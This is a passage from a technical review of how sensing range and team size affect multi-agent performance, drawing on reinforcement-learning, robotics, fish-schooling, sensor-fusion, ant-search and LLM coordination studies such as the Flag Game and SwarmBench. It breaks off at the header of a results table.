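Sur, Raghavan and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogenous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained StarCraft teams at one sensing range, then tested them without retraining after cutting that range by a third and by two-thirds. They tested ordinary QMIX, a version in which agents receive all their teammates' raw observations, and a version in which agents exchange learned messages and use them to predict the state of the whole battle. The table gives win rates in per cent at the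 training range and after each cut. TigerClaw is a recreation of a US Army training scenario.

| Scenario | Range | QMIX | With teammates' observations | With a predicted state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 9 → 6 → 3 | 100 → 79 → 0 | 99 → 11 → 0 | 100 → 94 → 0 |
| TigerClaw | 30 → 20 → 10 | 88 → 71 → 43 | 88 → 74 → 65 | 90 → 81 → 64 |
| Scout and ten ground units | 9 → 6 → 3 | 47 → 47 → 43 | 98 → 96 → 91 | 99 → 98 → 92 |

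The stalkers win by shooting, retreating from the slower zealots and shooting again, so they need to know how close each zealot is. A stalker trained with a sensing range of 9 learns that a blank entry means an enemy is dead or far away. When its range drops to 3, a zealot four units away also produces a blank entry, and the stalker has probably never learned to retreat when an entry is blank.

Pooling the observations made the stalkers more sensitive to a shorter sensing range. At range 6, they won 11% of games, against 79% for ordinary QMIX, possibly because each policy received three altered observations instead of one. QMIX agents that also knew everyone's starting positions fell to 57%, even though the shorter range did not affect that extra information. They may have learned to combine it with a view they no longer had.

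In the scout scenario, the cut barely affected QMIX. Its policies had learned to win only about half their battles at range 9, evidently without relying much on what lay more than three units away. The small loss doesn't rule out gains from training with more distant information, and Yu and colleagues found large gains from training with longer ranges on this same map.

Sur and colleagues did not train a team at range 3, so the stalkers' collapse also does not show that this range is too short to win with. In the *CTDS* experiments, ordinary QMIX trained with a range of only 2 won most of its battles against 64 zerglings, though on a different map.

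These tests can also leak information. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* takes policies trained at range 9 and runs them at ranges of 5 and 15, but at range 5 the list of available actions can still reveal enemies that the observation hides. In the paper's grid puzzles, switching to a full view also replaces the agent's own coordinates with the map's. A policy may therefore fail after the switch because it can't read the new coordinates, even if the extra cells are useful.

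### Robots that do as well with less

Some tasks don't need a wide view. In *Less Is More*, Zhao, Rantala and colleagues (2023) trained MAPPO on two simulated tasks. In one, eight agents spread out to cover eight landmarks, and each observed its nearest two, four, six or eight agents. In the other, pursuers surrounded evaders, and each saw a square 7, 10 or 14 cells wide. Returns were similar at every setting. The critic received a joined state here too, so joining observations does not always cause a decline.

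The same paper gives an example from control engineering in which a wider view does harm. Two connected areas each have a generator whose output a controller adjusts to keep the power frequency steady. When each controller responds only to its own area, a disturbance in area 1 has little effect on area 2. When both respond to both areas, the generator in area 2 changes its output when area 2 doesn't need it, which disturbs the frequency there. But Zhao, Rantala and colleagues set the strength of these responses by hand. A controller that sees both areas could give the other area a weight of zero and match the local controller exactly, as the proof requires.

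Their main experiment used a real robot, an arm mounted on a wheeled base, which had to bring its gripper to a target. They compared three ways of controlling it:

- a single controller that sees everything and moves both parts
- two agents, one for the base and one for the arm, that both see everything
- two agents that each see their own part, the gripper's position and the target

All three learned the task in simulation with similar returns, then ran on the real robot without further training. When everything worked, the single controller got closest to the targets, but the other two were only slightly behind. The researchers then disabled the arm, so the base alone had to bring the gripper to the target. The agents with partial views now got closest, while the two agents with full views moved away from the target in all three trials. When the arm also started from an unfamiliar position,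 only the agents with partial views succeeded consistently. Simulated tests with ten repetitions per target gave the same result.

A base agent that receives the arm's 18 joint readings has learned to act on them while the arm was moving normally, so a frozen arm can give it unfamiliar readings. The base agent with a partial view avoids this problem because it never receives them. It sees where the gripper is and drives until the gripper reaches the target.

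However, the agents in this comparison differed in more than their view. According to the training description, those with partial views had separate networks, while those with full views shared one. Zhao, Rantala and colleagues also suspect that the two agents with full views needed more training data. They never trained any controller with a disabled arm. A full-view controller trained with one could have learned to recognise the failure from the joint readings and compensate for it, which the base agent with a partial view cannot do.

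## Adding agents with the same narrow view

A designer can also leave the sensors alone and add agents. With a sensing range of 1, a forager sees 9% of the 10x10 grid. If the agents stand at random and we ignore the edges, the probability that at least one of $N$ agents sees a particular item is

$$1-(1-0.09)^N$$

This is 31% for four agents, 53% for eight and 78% for 16. Each new agent adds less than the one before, because its window overlaps more with the others. An agent also adds labour, such as the strength to lift food. But it takes up space, makes it harder for every agent to learn which actions earned the shared reward, and adds another partial view for the team to reconcile.

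### Fish that find the shade together

*Emergent Sensing of Complex Environments by Mobile Animal Groups* (Berdahl, Torney and colleagues, 2013) tested how well golden shiners, small freshwater fish that prefer dark water, followed a dark area that moved around a tank. According to Princeton University's *The effective collective* (2013), the groups ranged from a single fish to 256, and performance rose sharply once a group covered a large enough area. Lone fish swam almost at random. According to the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Collective Sensing*, individual fish were largely unable to detect the light gradient, whatever the size of their group.

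Each fish adjusts its speed to the brightness at its own position, swimming faster in the light and slower in the dark. Brightness at a single point has no direction, so this rule alone cannot lead a fish to the shade. But shiners also stay close to their neighbours. When one side of a school enters a dark patch, it slows down while the other side keeps its speed, so the school turns towards the dark. Suppose a school one metre wide has its left edge in shade, moving at 10 cm per second, and its right edge in light, moving at 20 cm per second. If the fish keep their places, the school turns left by about 6 degrees per second.

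This differs from the usual "wisdom of crowds". National Geographic's *The real wisdom of the crowds* (2013) contrasts the shiners with the 787 villagers whose guesses at the weight of an ox averaged out almost exactly right. Each villager had an estimate of the weight, whereas a single shiner has no estimate of where the dark water lies. The direction can be found only from the group's combined observations, which the fish use by reacting to each other's movements, without sending messages.

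The light pattern also included small dark patches that moved at random. A small school can fit inside one and lose track of the larger dark area, which is probably why covering more of the tank helps.

More fish do not always help, however. Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini (2018), in *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools*, repeated the experiment with groups of 16, 32, 64 and 128 shiners. They found the same mechanism but no significant effect of group size. Their explanation is that a school of 128 covers more area than the dark spot, so some fish remain in the light even when the school follows the spot perfectly. They tested no group smaller than 16, so their result does not contradict the finding that a school does better than a lone fish.

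They also tested rummy-nose tetras, which can sense the light gradient individually. The tetras did better than the shiners overall, but their performance fell as the group grew. In simulations, too, larger groups gained less from individual gradient sensing. Extra neighbours help less when each fish can already find the shade alone, and they still take up room in the shade.

### More labour, less room

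Some tasks need more agents for their strength. *TeamHOI* (2026) trained one policy to control teams of two to eight simulated agents carrying a table together. With a table of normal weight, teams of every size succeeded almost every time, so two agents left little room for more agents to improve the result. The paper also tested a table five times as heavy, where extra strength is more likely to matter.

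Where agents can work separately, we can measure what each one adds. Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026), in *Post-Training Policy Replication*, used a 49x25 grid with 80 objects, where each agent sees a 7x7 window. A new object appears whenever an agent collects one, so the supply never runs out. These are the results for teams trained from scratch at each size:

| Agents | Objects collected per episode | Objects per agent |
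|---|---|---|
| 3 | 117.8 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 143.8 | 36.0 |
| 5 | 150.0 | 30.0 |

The fourth agent adds 26 objects and the fifth only 6, partly because of how the test divides the work. One agent may collect anywhere, but all the others must work in the same half of the map, so each additional agent joins the crowded half. Each agent also receives its assigned region and a map of its teammates' regions, so it has more information than a purely local view would provide.

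Training also accounts for some of the difference. With a better starting policy, three agents reached 133.8 objects and five reached 163.2. The two extra agents added about 29 objects, but the number per agent still fell from 44.6 to 32.6.

Crowding can also lower the team's total, as it did for robots trained by MAPPO in Aina and Ha's tunnel.

### Learning from a shared reward

When agents share a reward, each has to work out how much of it resulted from its own actions, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose each agent independently has an equal chance of scoring 1 for success or 0 for failure, and every agent receives the team's average score. The table shows how much an agent can learn about its own score from the average, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

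| Team size | Effect of an agent's own success on the reward | Information about its own success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.50 bits |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.22 bits |
| 8 | 1/8 | 0.10 bits |

Giving each agent the total instead of the average does not help, because it restores the size of the agent's own effect but increases the variation caused by teammates by the same factor.

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, turned this problem into a theorem. They define the team reward as

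$$TR_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the reward that agent $j$ earns individually. As the team grows, this average varies less and less around its mean. They conclude that the information it carries about the team's actions falls to zero, which leaves agents unable to learn.

That conclusion is too strong if agents receive exact rewards. In the example above, the average of four scores has five possible values and carries 2.03 bits about the team's actions, compared with 1 bit for a single agent. The total information vanishes only if learners cannot distinguish small differences in reward. But each agent's share of it shrinks either way, which is enough to slow learning.

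Their theory assumes that all agents can observe the state, so a longer sensing range would not remove this problem. But agents have partial views in three of their four test environments.

#### Why some sharing helps

Radke and colleagues prove that sharing a reward also has an advantage in certain environments. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if someone keeps a nearby river clean, but cleaning itself brings no reward, so an agent working alone has no immediate reason to do it. If the agent receives part of the reward for every apple a teammate picks, cleaning becomes worthwhile. With more teammates, it is more likely that someone is picking apples while the agent cleans.

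The best team size therefore balances the two effects. In a small game where one agent must activate a reward so that another can collect it, a lone agent earned 25.2% of the theoretical maximum and a pair earned 66.5%. Larger teams were further from optimal behaviour because they activated the reward too often and collected it too rarely.

In Cleanup, where each agent sees a 15x15 window, teams of two and four earned the most. In the team of four, two agents cleaned different parts of the river while the other two picked apples. With six agents, three cleaned the river, but two of them tended to clean the same stretch. In Neural MMO, a simulated world where agents need both food and water, teams of two to four also did best.

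These scores are averages per agent, so a larger team with a lower score may still collect more in total. Radke and colleagues used agents that learn independently. Methods such as QMIX are designed to divide credit among agents during training, so the best team size with them may be larger.

### Regret as the team grows

Liu, Mohanty and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, measured how far teams of different sizes fall short of a central planner that knows everything. Each team has to find and serve as many tasks as it has agents, with one agent per task. The planner chooses the assignment that maximises

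$$\sum_j w_j \log u_j$$

where $w_j$ is the importance of task $j$, and $u_j$ is higher when the agent assigned to it has suitable skills and travels a short distance. The logarithm penalises very poor service to any one task. Regret is the planner's value minus the team's, averaged over 100 episodes.

The first of their two methods, EG-MARL, uses the planner's assignments to guide training. The trained policies rely on local observations and messages relayed between neighbours. The second method is online assignment, in which agents explore until they have found a certain number of tasks, and a central procedure then assigns those tasks to the agents. This method assumes unlimited communication range.

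| | 3 agents | 7 agents | 10 agents | 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EG-MARL, total regret | 0.08 | 3.99 | 6.2 | 9.88 |
| EG-MARL, regret per task | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Online assignment, total regret | 2.22 | 0.97 | 3.7 | 7.05 |
| Online assignment, regret per task | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Regret is a sum over tasks, and the number of tasks grows with the team. Dividing regret by the number of tasks removes most of EG-MARL's increase between seven and 15 agents, although the jump from three to seven remains. The time EG-MARL needs to finish all the tasks rises only slightly, from 2.86 with three agents to 3.01 with 15.

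Online assignment's regret fell when the team grew from three agents to seven, but a change in settings may explain the drop. The team of three waited to find two tasks before assigning them, while the team of seven waited for three tasks. When seven agents waited for only two tasks, their regret was 2.48 instead of 0.97.

Crowding also increases with team size. Liu and colleagues enlarged the map to keep the density of agents constant, but their dimensions give 2.1 square units per agent in the smallest team and 0.7 in the largest. They acknowledge that using different test environments may bias the comparison. The results therefore show that larger teams fell further behind the planner on larger problems, but they do not isolate the effect of adding an agent to the same problem.

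### Copying a policy into a larger team

Credit assignment is a training problem, so copying a trained policy into a larger team avoids it. Any drop in performance then comes from the new task, from situations that did not occur in training, or from giving every agent the same policy.

The policy's input must keep the same length when the team grows. Takahagi and colleagues achieved this by marking all nearby agents on one map, instead of using a separate map for each teammate. They trained four agents with separate policies, then copied one of these policies to every member of a new team. The next table compares the average rewards of these new teams with those of teams trained at the target size.

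| Agents | Trained at this size | Copied policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103.1 | 116.1 | +12.6% |
| 4 | 141.5 | 131.5 | −7.1% |
| 5 | 145.6 | 140.3 | −3.6% |

In the four-agent row, the team size did not change, so the 7.1% drop in reward came from copying alone. Agents with their own policies tended to divide their half of the map among themselves, while copies of one policy spread out evenly over it. The loss with five agents was smaller than 7.1%, so it is not evidence that the extra agent caused difficulty.

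The gain with three agents is mostly due to training time. The copied policy had trained for 30,000 episodes and the three-agent team for 10,000. Both teams collected almost the same number of objects, and Takahagi and colleagues attribute the higher reward to better coordination, such as avoiding collisions.

A copied policy is also a useful starting point for further training. After 5,000 more episodes, a team of five scored 2.5% higher than a team trained from scratch for 50,000. This takes 90% less training at the new size, but requires an existing four-agent policy. For teams of six and eight, Takahagi and colleagues checked only where the agents collected objects and did not compare their scores with those of teams trained from scratch.

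*TeamHOI* went further beyond its training sizes, using a policy trained with up to eight agents to control teams of 12 and 16 carrying large tables. It reports robust performance overall. The agents push and lift the same object, so an additional agent can contribute force without having to find a separate task.

Competition makes transfer to larger teams harder. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained six agents to achieve fair outcomes, then ran their policy with 24. Its measure of unfairness can be no higher than the number of agents. The larger team scored 1.85 with little contention, which is close to fair, but 8.8 with heavy contention. Neither training on several team sizes nor rescaling the inputs to stay comparable as the team grew solved this. Relative to team size, the policy's attention remained as selective as before. The evidence points to contention as the difficulty, since the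 same policy coped with 24 agents when there was less of it.

### The Flag Game

Agents that can talk to each other still have to reconcile what they see. Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), in *Flag Game*, studied this with language-model agents that try to identify which of 28 countries a hidden flag belongs to. Each agent receives a random crop covering one-sixteenth of the flag and keeps it throughout the game. Adding agents therefore gives the team more crops without widening any agent's view.

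In the pairwise version, the game repeatedly picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker names a country and gives a one-sentence reason, based on its crop and the messages it remembers. The listener adds this to its memory, which holds up to eight messages. The number of exchanges is proportional to team size, but a game ends early if all agents agree in five checks in a row. Accuracy is the average share of agents that name the right country at the end.

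With teams of GPT-4o agents, accuracy peaked at 16 and then fell. Pavlova and Tanaka count a game as a consensus if at least 85% of agents name the same country. It is polarised if there is no consensus and at least two countries have 25% each, and fragmented otherwise. They also tried other thresholds, which produced these ranges:

| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Polarised | Fragmented |
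|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% | 0–11% |
| 8 | 47% | 5–24% | 26–45% | 0–21% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% | 0–32% |
| 32 | 42–47% | 0% | 32–55% | 0–26% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% | 0–29% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% | 0–5% |

Teams of 16 agree on the right answer no more often than teams of four. Their accuracy is higher because they are often divided, with some agents right, where teams of four would agree on a wrong answer. Beyond 16 agents, correct consensus also becomes less common. With about 40 games per team size, the difference in correct consensus between 16 and 128 agents is only about five games, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

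One game shows how a larger team can become divided. The French flag has blue, white and red vertical stripes, and Peru's has red, white and red. A crop with blue rules out Peru, but a red and white crop fits both. Four agents had too little decisive evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

An ideal team that pooled its crops would do no worse with more of them, because one crop showing blue would rule out Peru. These agents instead exchange conclusions and short reasons, so an agent that has seen only red and white can keep believing the answer is Peru and persuading others, even if a teammate has seen blue.

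#### What coverage explains

Pavlova and Tanaka model this with two possible answers, the truth and one rival. A crop convinces an agent of the truth with probability $a_T$ or of the rival with probability $a_R$, and otherwise leaves it undecided. Convinced agents never change their minds, while undecided agents copy the answers they hear.

The rival evidence is misleading rather than conclusive, because every crop comes from the true flag. Still, the agents it convinces behave as if it were decisive. The probabilities that a team has no agent convinced of the truth, or none convinced of the rival, are

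$$P(\text{none for truth}) = (1-a_T)^N, \qquad P(\text{none for rival}) = (1-a_R)^N$$

For one of their figures, Pavlova and Tanaka set $a_T + a_R$ to 0.45 and the rival's share of that sum to 0.35, so $a_T = 0.2925$ and $a_R = 0.1575$. They chose the total to match the broad pattern of the results, but they measured the rival's share in actual games, by showing each crop to an agent 50 times and allowing only the two answers.

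| Agents | None convinced of the truth | None convinced of the rival | Both kinds present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 34% |
| 8 | 6% | 25% | 69% |
| 16 | 0.4% | 6% | 93% |
| 32 | under 0.01% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

A small team may have no agent convinced of the correct answer. Its undecided agents can then settle on the wrong answer, either by chance as they copy one another or by following an agent convinced of it. If some agents are convinced of the correct answer and none of the wrong one, the correct answer eventually spreads to everyone. If the team has agents convinced of each answer, neither group can convert the other, and the undecided agents keep hearing both answers.

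#### Why coverage alone gives no peak

It is tempting to conclude that accuracy must peak after evidence for the truth has arrived but before evidence for the rival has. But more rival supporters do not lower average accuracy if supporters of the truth increase in the same proportion. Suppose undecided agents accept either answer equally readily. The expected share of the team that gives the right answer is then

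$$p\,(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q$$

where $p = a_T/(a_T+a_R)$ is the chance that a convinced agent supports the truth, and $q = (1-a_T-a_R)^N$ is the chance that the team has no convinced agent. Here $p$ is 65%, whatever the team size. If at least one agent is convinced, the expected share is therefore 65%, and if none is, it is 50%. Adding agents only makes the second case rarer. With these numbers, expected accuracy rises from 63.6% with four agents to 65.0% with 16 and then stays there.

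Adding agents changes how the results are distributed. Small teams often end up entirely right or entirely wrong, while very large ones settle near 65% for the truth and 35% for the rival, which counts as polarised. The model can therefore reproduce the shift from wrong consensus to polarisation without a fall in average accuracy. Making undecided agents slightly more willing to accept the truth does not produce a peak in this example either.

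Pavlova and Tanaka find a peak in accuracy only when they run the model with the rival's share measured in each actual game and average the results. The peak is at 32 agents, compared with 16 in the experiment. They suggest that the truth still spreads widely in teams where its supporters outnumber the rival's, but that undecided agents in evenly balanced teams are biased towards the rival. However, the bias they report using favours the truth, so this explanation does not fit their own settings, and the cause of the decline in larger teams remains unknown.

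They also caution against treating results from the game, which is a controlled test, as conclusions about deployed groups of agents. The trends may depend on the flags, the prompts, the format of the agents' memory and how the agents communicate. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which are older than the models in Chirra and colleagues' coordination tests.

#### Better use of the same crops

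How agents combine their views matters, as well as how many views they have. In a broadcast version where eight agents see all their teammates' current answers, changing only the instructions about how much weight to give those answers raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. In pairwise games with 16 agents, encouraging agents to rely on others helped up to a point, after which they copied too many mistakes.

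In the broadcast version, teams that combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams that used only one of them. The two models were about equally accurate from a crop alone but made different mistakes. In another version, a manager that sees no crop reads the agents' reports and gives the final answer. GPT-5.4 managers were right 57% of the time and GPT-4o managers about 48%.

Pavlova and Tanaka also replaced one agent's crop with an informative one. In a game with eight agents and the German flag, accuracy was 25% with the original crops. Three agents had identical uninformative crops. Giving the informative crop to one of them raised accuracy by 13 percentage points, to another by 50, and to the third by 75. The schedule of conversations let the third agent's information reach its teammates soonest. Each figure comes from a single game.

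They then gave better crops to one agent in eight at each of several team sizes and averaged ten runs. Accuracy rose by 40 points with eight agents but by only about 17 with 128.

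## Trading a wider view against a larger team

Suppose 40 robots are at random points in a square field 100 metres wide, and each can see 5 metres in every direction. Their owner can either fit longer-range sensors or buy more robots. The better choice depends on what is held equal between the two resulting teams. They might sense the same total area, cost the same, transmit the same number of bits or use the same amount of computation, and the better team can differ from one comparison to another.

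### What the team sees and what each agent knows

Suppose $N$ agents with sensing range $r$ stand at independent random points in an area $A$. Ignoring the edges, one agent sees a given point with probability $\pi r^2/A$, which takes the place of the foragers' 9% in the earlier formula. When each agent sees only a small part of the area, the result is very close to

$$\text{fraction seen} = 1 - e^{-N\pi r^2/A}$$

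For the field of 10,000 square metres, this gives:

| Team | Seen by the whole team | Seen by one robot | Teammates one robot can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 robots, range 5 | 27% | 0.8% | 0.3 |
| 80 robots, range 5 | 47% | 0.8% | 0.6 |
| 160 robots, range 5 | 72% | 0.8% | 1.2 |
| 40 robots, range 10 | 72% | 3.1% | 1.2 |

The formula squares the range but not the team size, so doubling the range increases the team's coverage as much as quadrupling the number of agents.

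The last two teams sense the same total area and have the same coverage. But a robot with a range of 10 sees four times as much of the field as a robot with a range of 5, and adding teammates does not widen any robot's view. When robots cannot exchange messages, this favours the longer range in tasks where several of them must know the same thing, as in cooperative foraging. The team of 160 has four times as many robots to do the work, which matters more when one robot can handle whatever it finds alone.

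Better positions can also increase coverage. If the 40 robots with a range of 10 stood in a regular honeycomb pattern, they could see the whole field apart from gaps at the edges. With a range of 5, they would see only 31% of it even if their views never overlapped, compared with 27% when placed at random.

Extra robots can add to what each robot knows if they relay messages. Suppose each robot can talk to the teammates it can see. In large random networks of this kind, messages start to reach a sizeable share of the team once each member has about 4.5 neighbours on average. That takes about 570 robots with a range of 5, or about 140 with a range of 10. With fewer neighbours, most messages stay within small clusters.

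### What a fixed budget buys

Let a robot without its sensor cost $b$, and let a sensor with range $r$ cost $c r^\alpha$. Coverage depends on $N r^2$, and a budget $B$ buys

$$N r^2 = \frac{B\,r^2}{b + c\,r^\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 2 or less, total coverage keeps rising with range, so the budget covers the most area with a few long-range robots. If $\alpha$ is greater than 2, coverage peaks at the range where the sensor makes up a fraction $2/\alpha$ of each robot's price.

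Radar has a high $\alpha$. The returning signal weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the range takes 16 times the power. If a sensor's price is proportional to its power, $\alpha$ is 4 and half the price of each robot should go on its sensor. Suppose a robot's body costs £1,000, a sensor with a range of 5 also costs £1,000, and the budget is £80,000. That buys 40 robots, which see 27% of the field. With a range of 10, each sensor costs £16,000, so the budget buys only four robots, which see 12%. With a range of 2.5, it buys 75 robots, which see 14%.

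These figures describe a single moment. A robot that drives in a straight line for a distance $d$ sees a strip $2r$ wide, plus half a circle at each end, for a total area of

$$2rd + \pi r^2$$

The farther the robot drives, the more the first term dominates, and that term grows with $r$ instead of $r^2$. For robots with a range of 5 that stand still, doubling the range is equivalent to having four times as many robots. The equivalent multiple falls to 2.9 after each robot has driven 10 metres and 2.3 after 50 metres, and it approaches 2 as the distance grows. The best share of the price to spend on the sensor also falls, from $2/\alpha$ towards $1/\alpha$, which is a quarter for radar. A long search therefore calls for more robots with cheaper sensors than a single snapshot does.

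### Many one-bit sensors or fewer detailed ones

Sometimes the scarce resource is communication. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2003), in *Decentralized Detection in Sensor Networks*, studied sensors that report to a fusion centre, which receives every message and decides which of two states the world is in, such as whether a signal is present or absent. At each time step, every sensor takes a noisy measurement and compresses it into a message. The channel carries at most $R$ bits per step in total, so the designer can use $R$ sensors that send one bit each or fewer sensors that send more bits.

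They proved that for a known signal in Gaussian noise, $R$ identical one-bit sensors are the best choice as the number of measurements per sensor grows. The proof depends on how fast the centre's probability of error falls, which is roughly $e^{-TC}$ after $T$ steps. The rate $C$ is at most the sum of the sensors' separate contributions, and equals that sum when the sensors are identical.

Let $C^*$ be the contribution of a sensor that sends its measurements in full. A sensor that uses two or more bits contributes at most $C^*$, and so at most $C^*/2$ per bit. One-bit sensors therefore contribute at least as much per bit as any others whenever a single bit preserves at least half of $C^*$.

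With Gaussian noise, it always does. Suppose the measurement averages $-m$ in one state and $+m$ in the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the sensor reports only whether its measurement is positive. If this bit is wrong with probability $p$, then

$$C^* = \frac{m^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad C_{\text{one bit}} = -\ln\!\big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)$$

The bit preserves 64% of $C^*$ for very weak signals, 63% when the two averages are two standard deviations apart, and 58% when they are six apart, approaching 50% only for extremely strong signals. With eight bits per step and averages two standard deviations apart, eight one-bit sensors achieve a rate of 2.5, while four two-bit sensors achieve at most 2.0.

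The theorem assumes that extra sensors use no resources beyond the bits they send, that all sensors are equally good, and that their errors are independent, which would not hold for eight cameras looking through the same fog. "Detail" here means the precision of a message, not sensing range. Most importantly, the fusion centre combines all the bits and makes the only decision. In a Dec-POMDP, each agent has to act on its own history, so eight agents with one bit each could do much worse than the centre. The result supports large teams of simple sensors when one decision-maker reads their reports, as the manager does in one version of the Flag Game.

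### How many ants it takes to find food

Search on an infinite grid is one case where no finite increase in range can replace another agent. *How Many Ants Does It Take to Find the Food?* (Emek, Langner and colleagues, 2014) studies ants that start together and look for food in an unknown cell. Each ant's memory is fixed and does not grow with the distance to the food, so it cannot count its steps without limit. Each ant knows the compass directions and can communicate only with ants in its own cell.

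A single deterministic ant with a finite sensing range cannot see every cell of an infinite blank grid. Its view is the same everywhere, so it must eventually return to an earlier memory state and repeat the same moves, either walking in a loop or drifting in one direction. Everything it ever sees therefore lies within a strip of limited width. Doubling its range widens the strip but leaves infinitely many cells unseen.

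Extra ants solve this by serving as landmarks. In one simple scheme with five ants, four guides stand north, east, south and west of the start, each $d$ cells away, and an explorer traces a diamond by walking diagonally from one guide to the next. When it reaches the eastern, southern or western guide, that guide moves one cell outwards. The northern guide waits until the explorer completes the circuit, then moves out with it, and they start again at distance $d+1$. The explorer only has to remember which side of the diamond it is on, because the guides' positions store the distance. It eventually visits every cell.

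Later work established the smallest numbers that are enough:

| Type of ant | Timing | Ants needed |
|---|---|---|
| deterministic | all ants act at every step | 3 |
| deterministic | an adversary chooses which ants act at each step | 4 |
| random choices allowed, finite average search time required | all ants act at every step | 3 |

Emek and colleagues gave the schemes with three and four deterministic ants. Brandt, Uitto and Wattenhofer (2018) proved in *A Tight Lower Bound for Semi-Synchronous Collaborative Grid Exploration* that three are too few in the semi-synchronous case. Cohen, Emek and colleagues (2017) proved the bound for ants that make random choices in *Exploring an Infinite Space with Finite Memory Scouts*. A lone ant that wanders at random reaches any given cell with probability 1, but its average time to get there is infinite.

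These numbers show whether a team can find the food, but not how quickly. If the food may be up to $D$ steps away, the ants have about $2D^2$ cells to check, or exactly 20,201 when $D = 100$. An ant that sees only its own cell checks at most one new cell per step, so in the worst case ten ants need at least about 2,000 steps and 100 ants about 200. Even a million ants need 100 steps, because one of them has to walk to the food. Feinerman, Korman and colleagues (2012) showed in *Collaborative Search on the Plane without Communication* that $k$ ants can find the food in a time of order $D + D^2/k$ without communicating, if they know roughly how many of them there are. Their ants need more memory than the ones above.

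A wider sensing range also reduces the second term. An ant with a range of 1 that walks in a straight line sees three new cells per step instead of one. For 100 such ants, the minimum time for checking cells falls to about 67 steps, less than the 100 it takes to walk to the furthest cells. Beyond this point, neither more ants nor a wider view can speed up the worst case much.

### Robots with their own destinations

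In multi-agent path finding, each robot has its own start and destination, and the robots must avoid colliding. Each extra robot adds a trip of its own and takes up space, rather than sharing the existing work. The main question is how much a robot needs to see as its surroundings fill up. With a range of 4, which gives a 9x9 view, two robots driving towards each other get about two steps' warning. If robots occupy 10% of the cells, that view contains about eight others, or 16 if the number of robots doubles. A view that was wide enough in an empty warehouse may then give a robot too little time to find a way round a queue.

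Messages can partly make up for a narrow view. In *SCRIMP*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) trained robots with views as small as 3x3 to exchange learned messages. These robots outperformed earlier learned planners with larger views.

Lin and Ma (2024), in *MFC-EQ*, gave robots a second goal, which was to stay in formation on the way. Each robot sees obstacles and neighbours only within a square window, but it also receives the relative positions of all its teammates. These are enough to work out how far the team is from the desired formation:

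$$F = \min_{\Delta} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert p_i - (g_i + \Delta) \rVert_1$$

Here $M$ is the number of robots, $p_i$ is robot $i$'s position and $g_i$ is its place in the formation. The shift $\Delta$ moves the whole formation to wherever it fits best, so $F$ is the smallest total number of steps needed to put every robot in place, ignoring obstacles. The robots don't need their absolute positions, since moving the whole team by the same amount leaves $F$ unchanged.

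Sending positions takes far less data than widening the view. If 20 robots form a straight line, the robot at one end needs a range of 19, and so a window of 1,521 cells, to see the robot at the other, but the relative positions of its 19 teammates take only 38 numbers. The policy also receives the average of the other robots' latest actions, which is five numbers, one for each possible action, whatever the size of the team. Lin and Ma report that this method outperformed several centralised planners and scaled to large teams.

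The positions don't include what is around distant teammates. A robot may know that a teammate has stopped 15 cells away but not see the wall in front of that teammate, whereas a wider view would show both.

#### Ignoring distant targets

A policy may need a narrower view to work in a larger team. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning Policies for Multi-Agent Control*, Hsu, Jeong and colleagues (2020) trained pursuers to keep track of moving targets. A pursuer receives six numbers for each target: its estimated distance and direction, how fast each is changing, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the target is currently within sensing range. The input therefore grows from 24 numbers for four targets to 6,000 for 1,000 targets.

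The network uses attention, so it can accept any number of targets, but a policy trained with four has not learned to handle 1,000. Hsu and colleagues therefore hid distant targets from each pursuer, which made its input resemble its training input. With this change, they took policies trained on a small problem, such as four pursuers and four targets, and ran them on a problem with 1,000 of each. They report minimal loss of performance.

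Hiding distant targets probably works because the number of pursuers grew with the number of targets, so a target that one pursuer ignored was likely to be near another. If four pursuers faced 1,000 targets and each considered only the nearest few, most of the targets would go untracked.

The pursuers also choose partly at random, which helps pursuers with identical policies split up, as in the XOR game. If two pursuers have the same closest target and each chooses it over a second target with probability 0.8, they go after different targets 32% of the time.

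The paper is unclear about how local the pursuers' information is. Its introduction says that pursuers share no observations once deployed, but in its formal model they have a common history of measurements. With a common history, a pursuer could know about a target that only a teammate's sensor had detected.

### SwarmBench

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, varied both view size and team size for language-model agents. Their benchmark, SwarmBench, has five tasks on a grid:

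- **Pursuit:** surround a prey that moves faster than the agents.
- **Synchronization:** switch every agent back and forth between two states at the same time.
- **Foraging:** find food behind walls and carry it to a nest.
- **Flocking:** move together as a group.
- **Transport:** push an obstacle out of the only exit, which takes at least five agents pushing in the same direction, and then leave.

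A separate copy of the language model, with no training on the tasks, controls each agent. In every round, an agent receives its current view, its four previous views and the messages sent to it in the previous round. It then chooses an action and can send an anonymous message of up to 120 characters.

Ruan and colleagues first tested 13 models with a 5x5 view, running each task five times. These are the average scores of the five models with the highest totals and of DeepSeek-R1, the only other model to score in Transport. The scales differ between tasks.

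| Model | Pursuit | Synchronization | Foraging | Flocking | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
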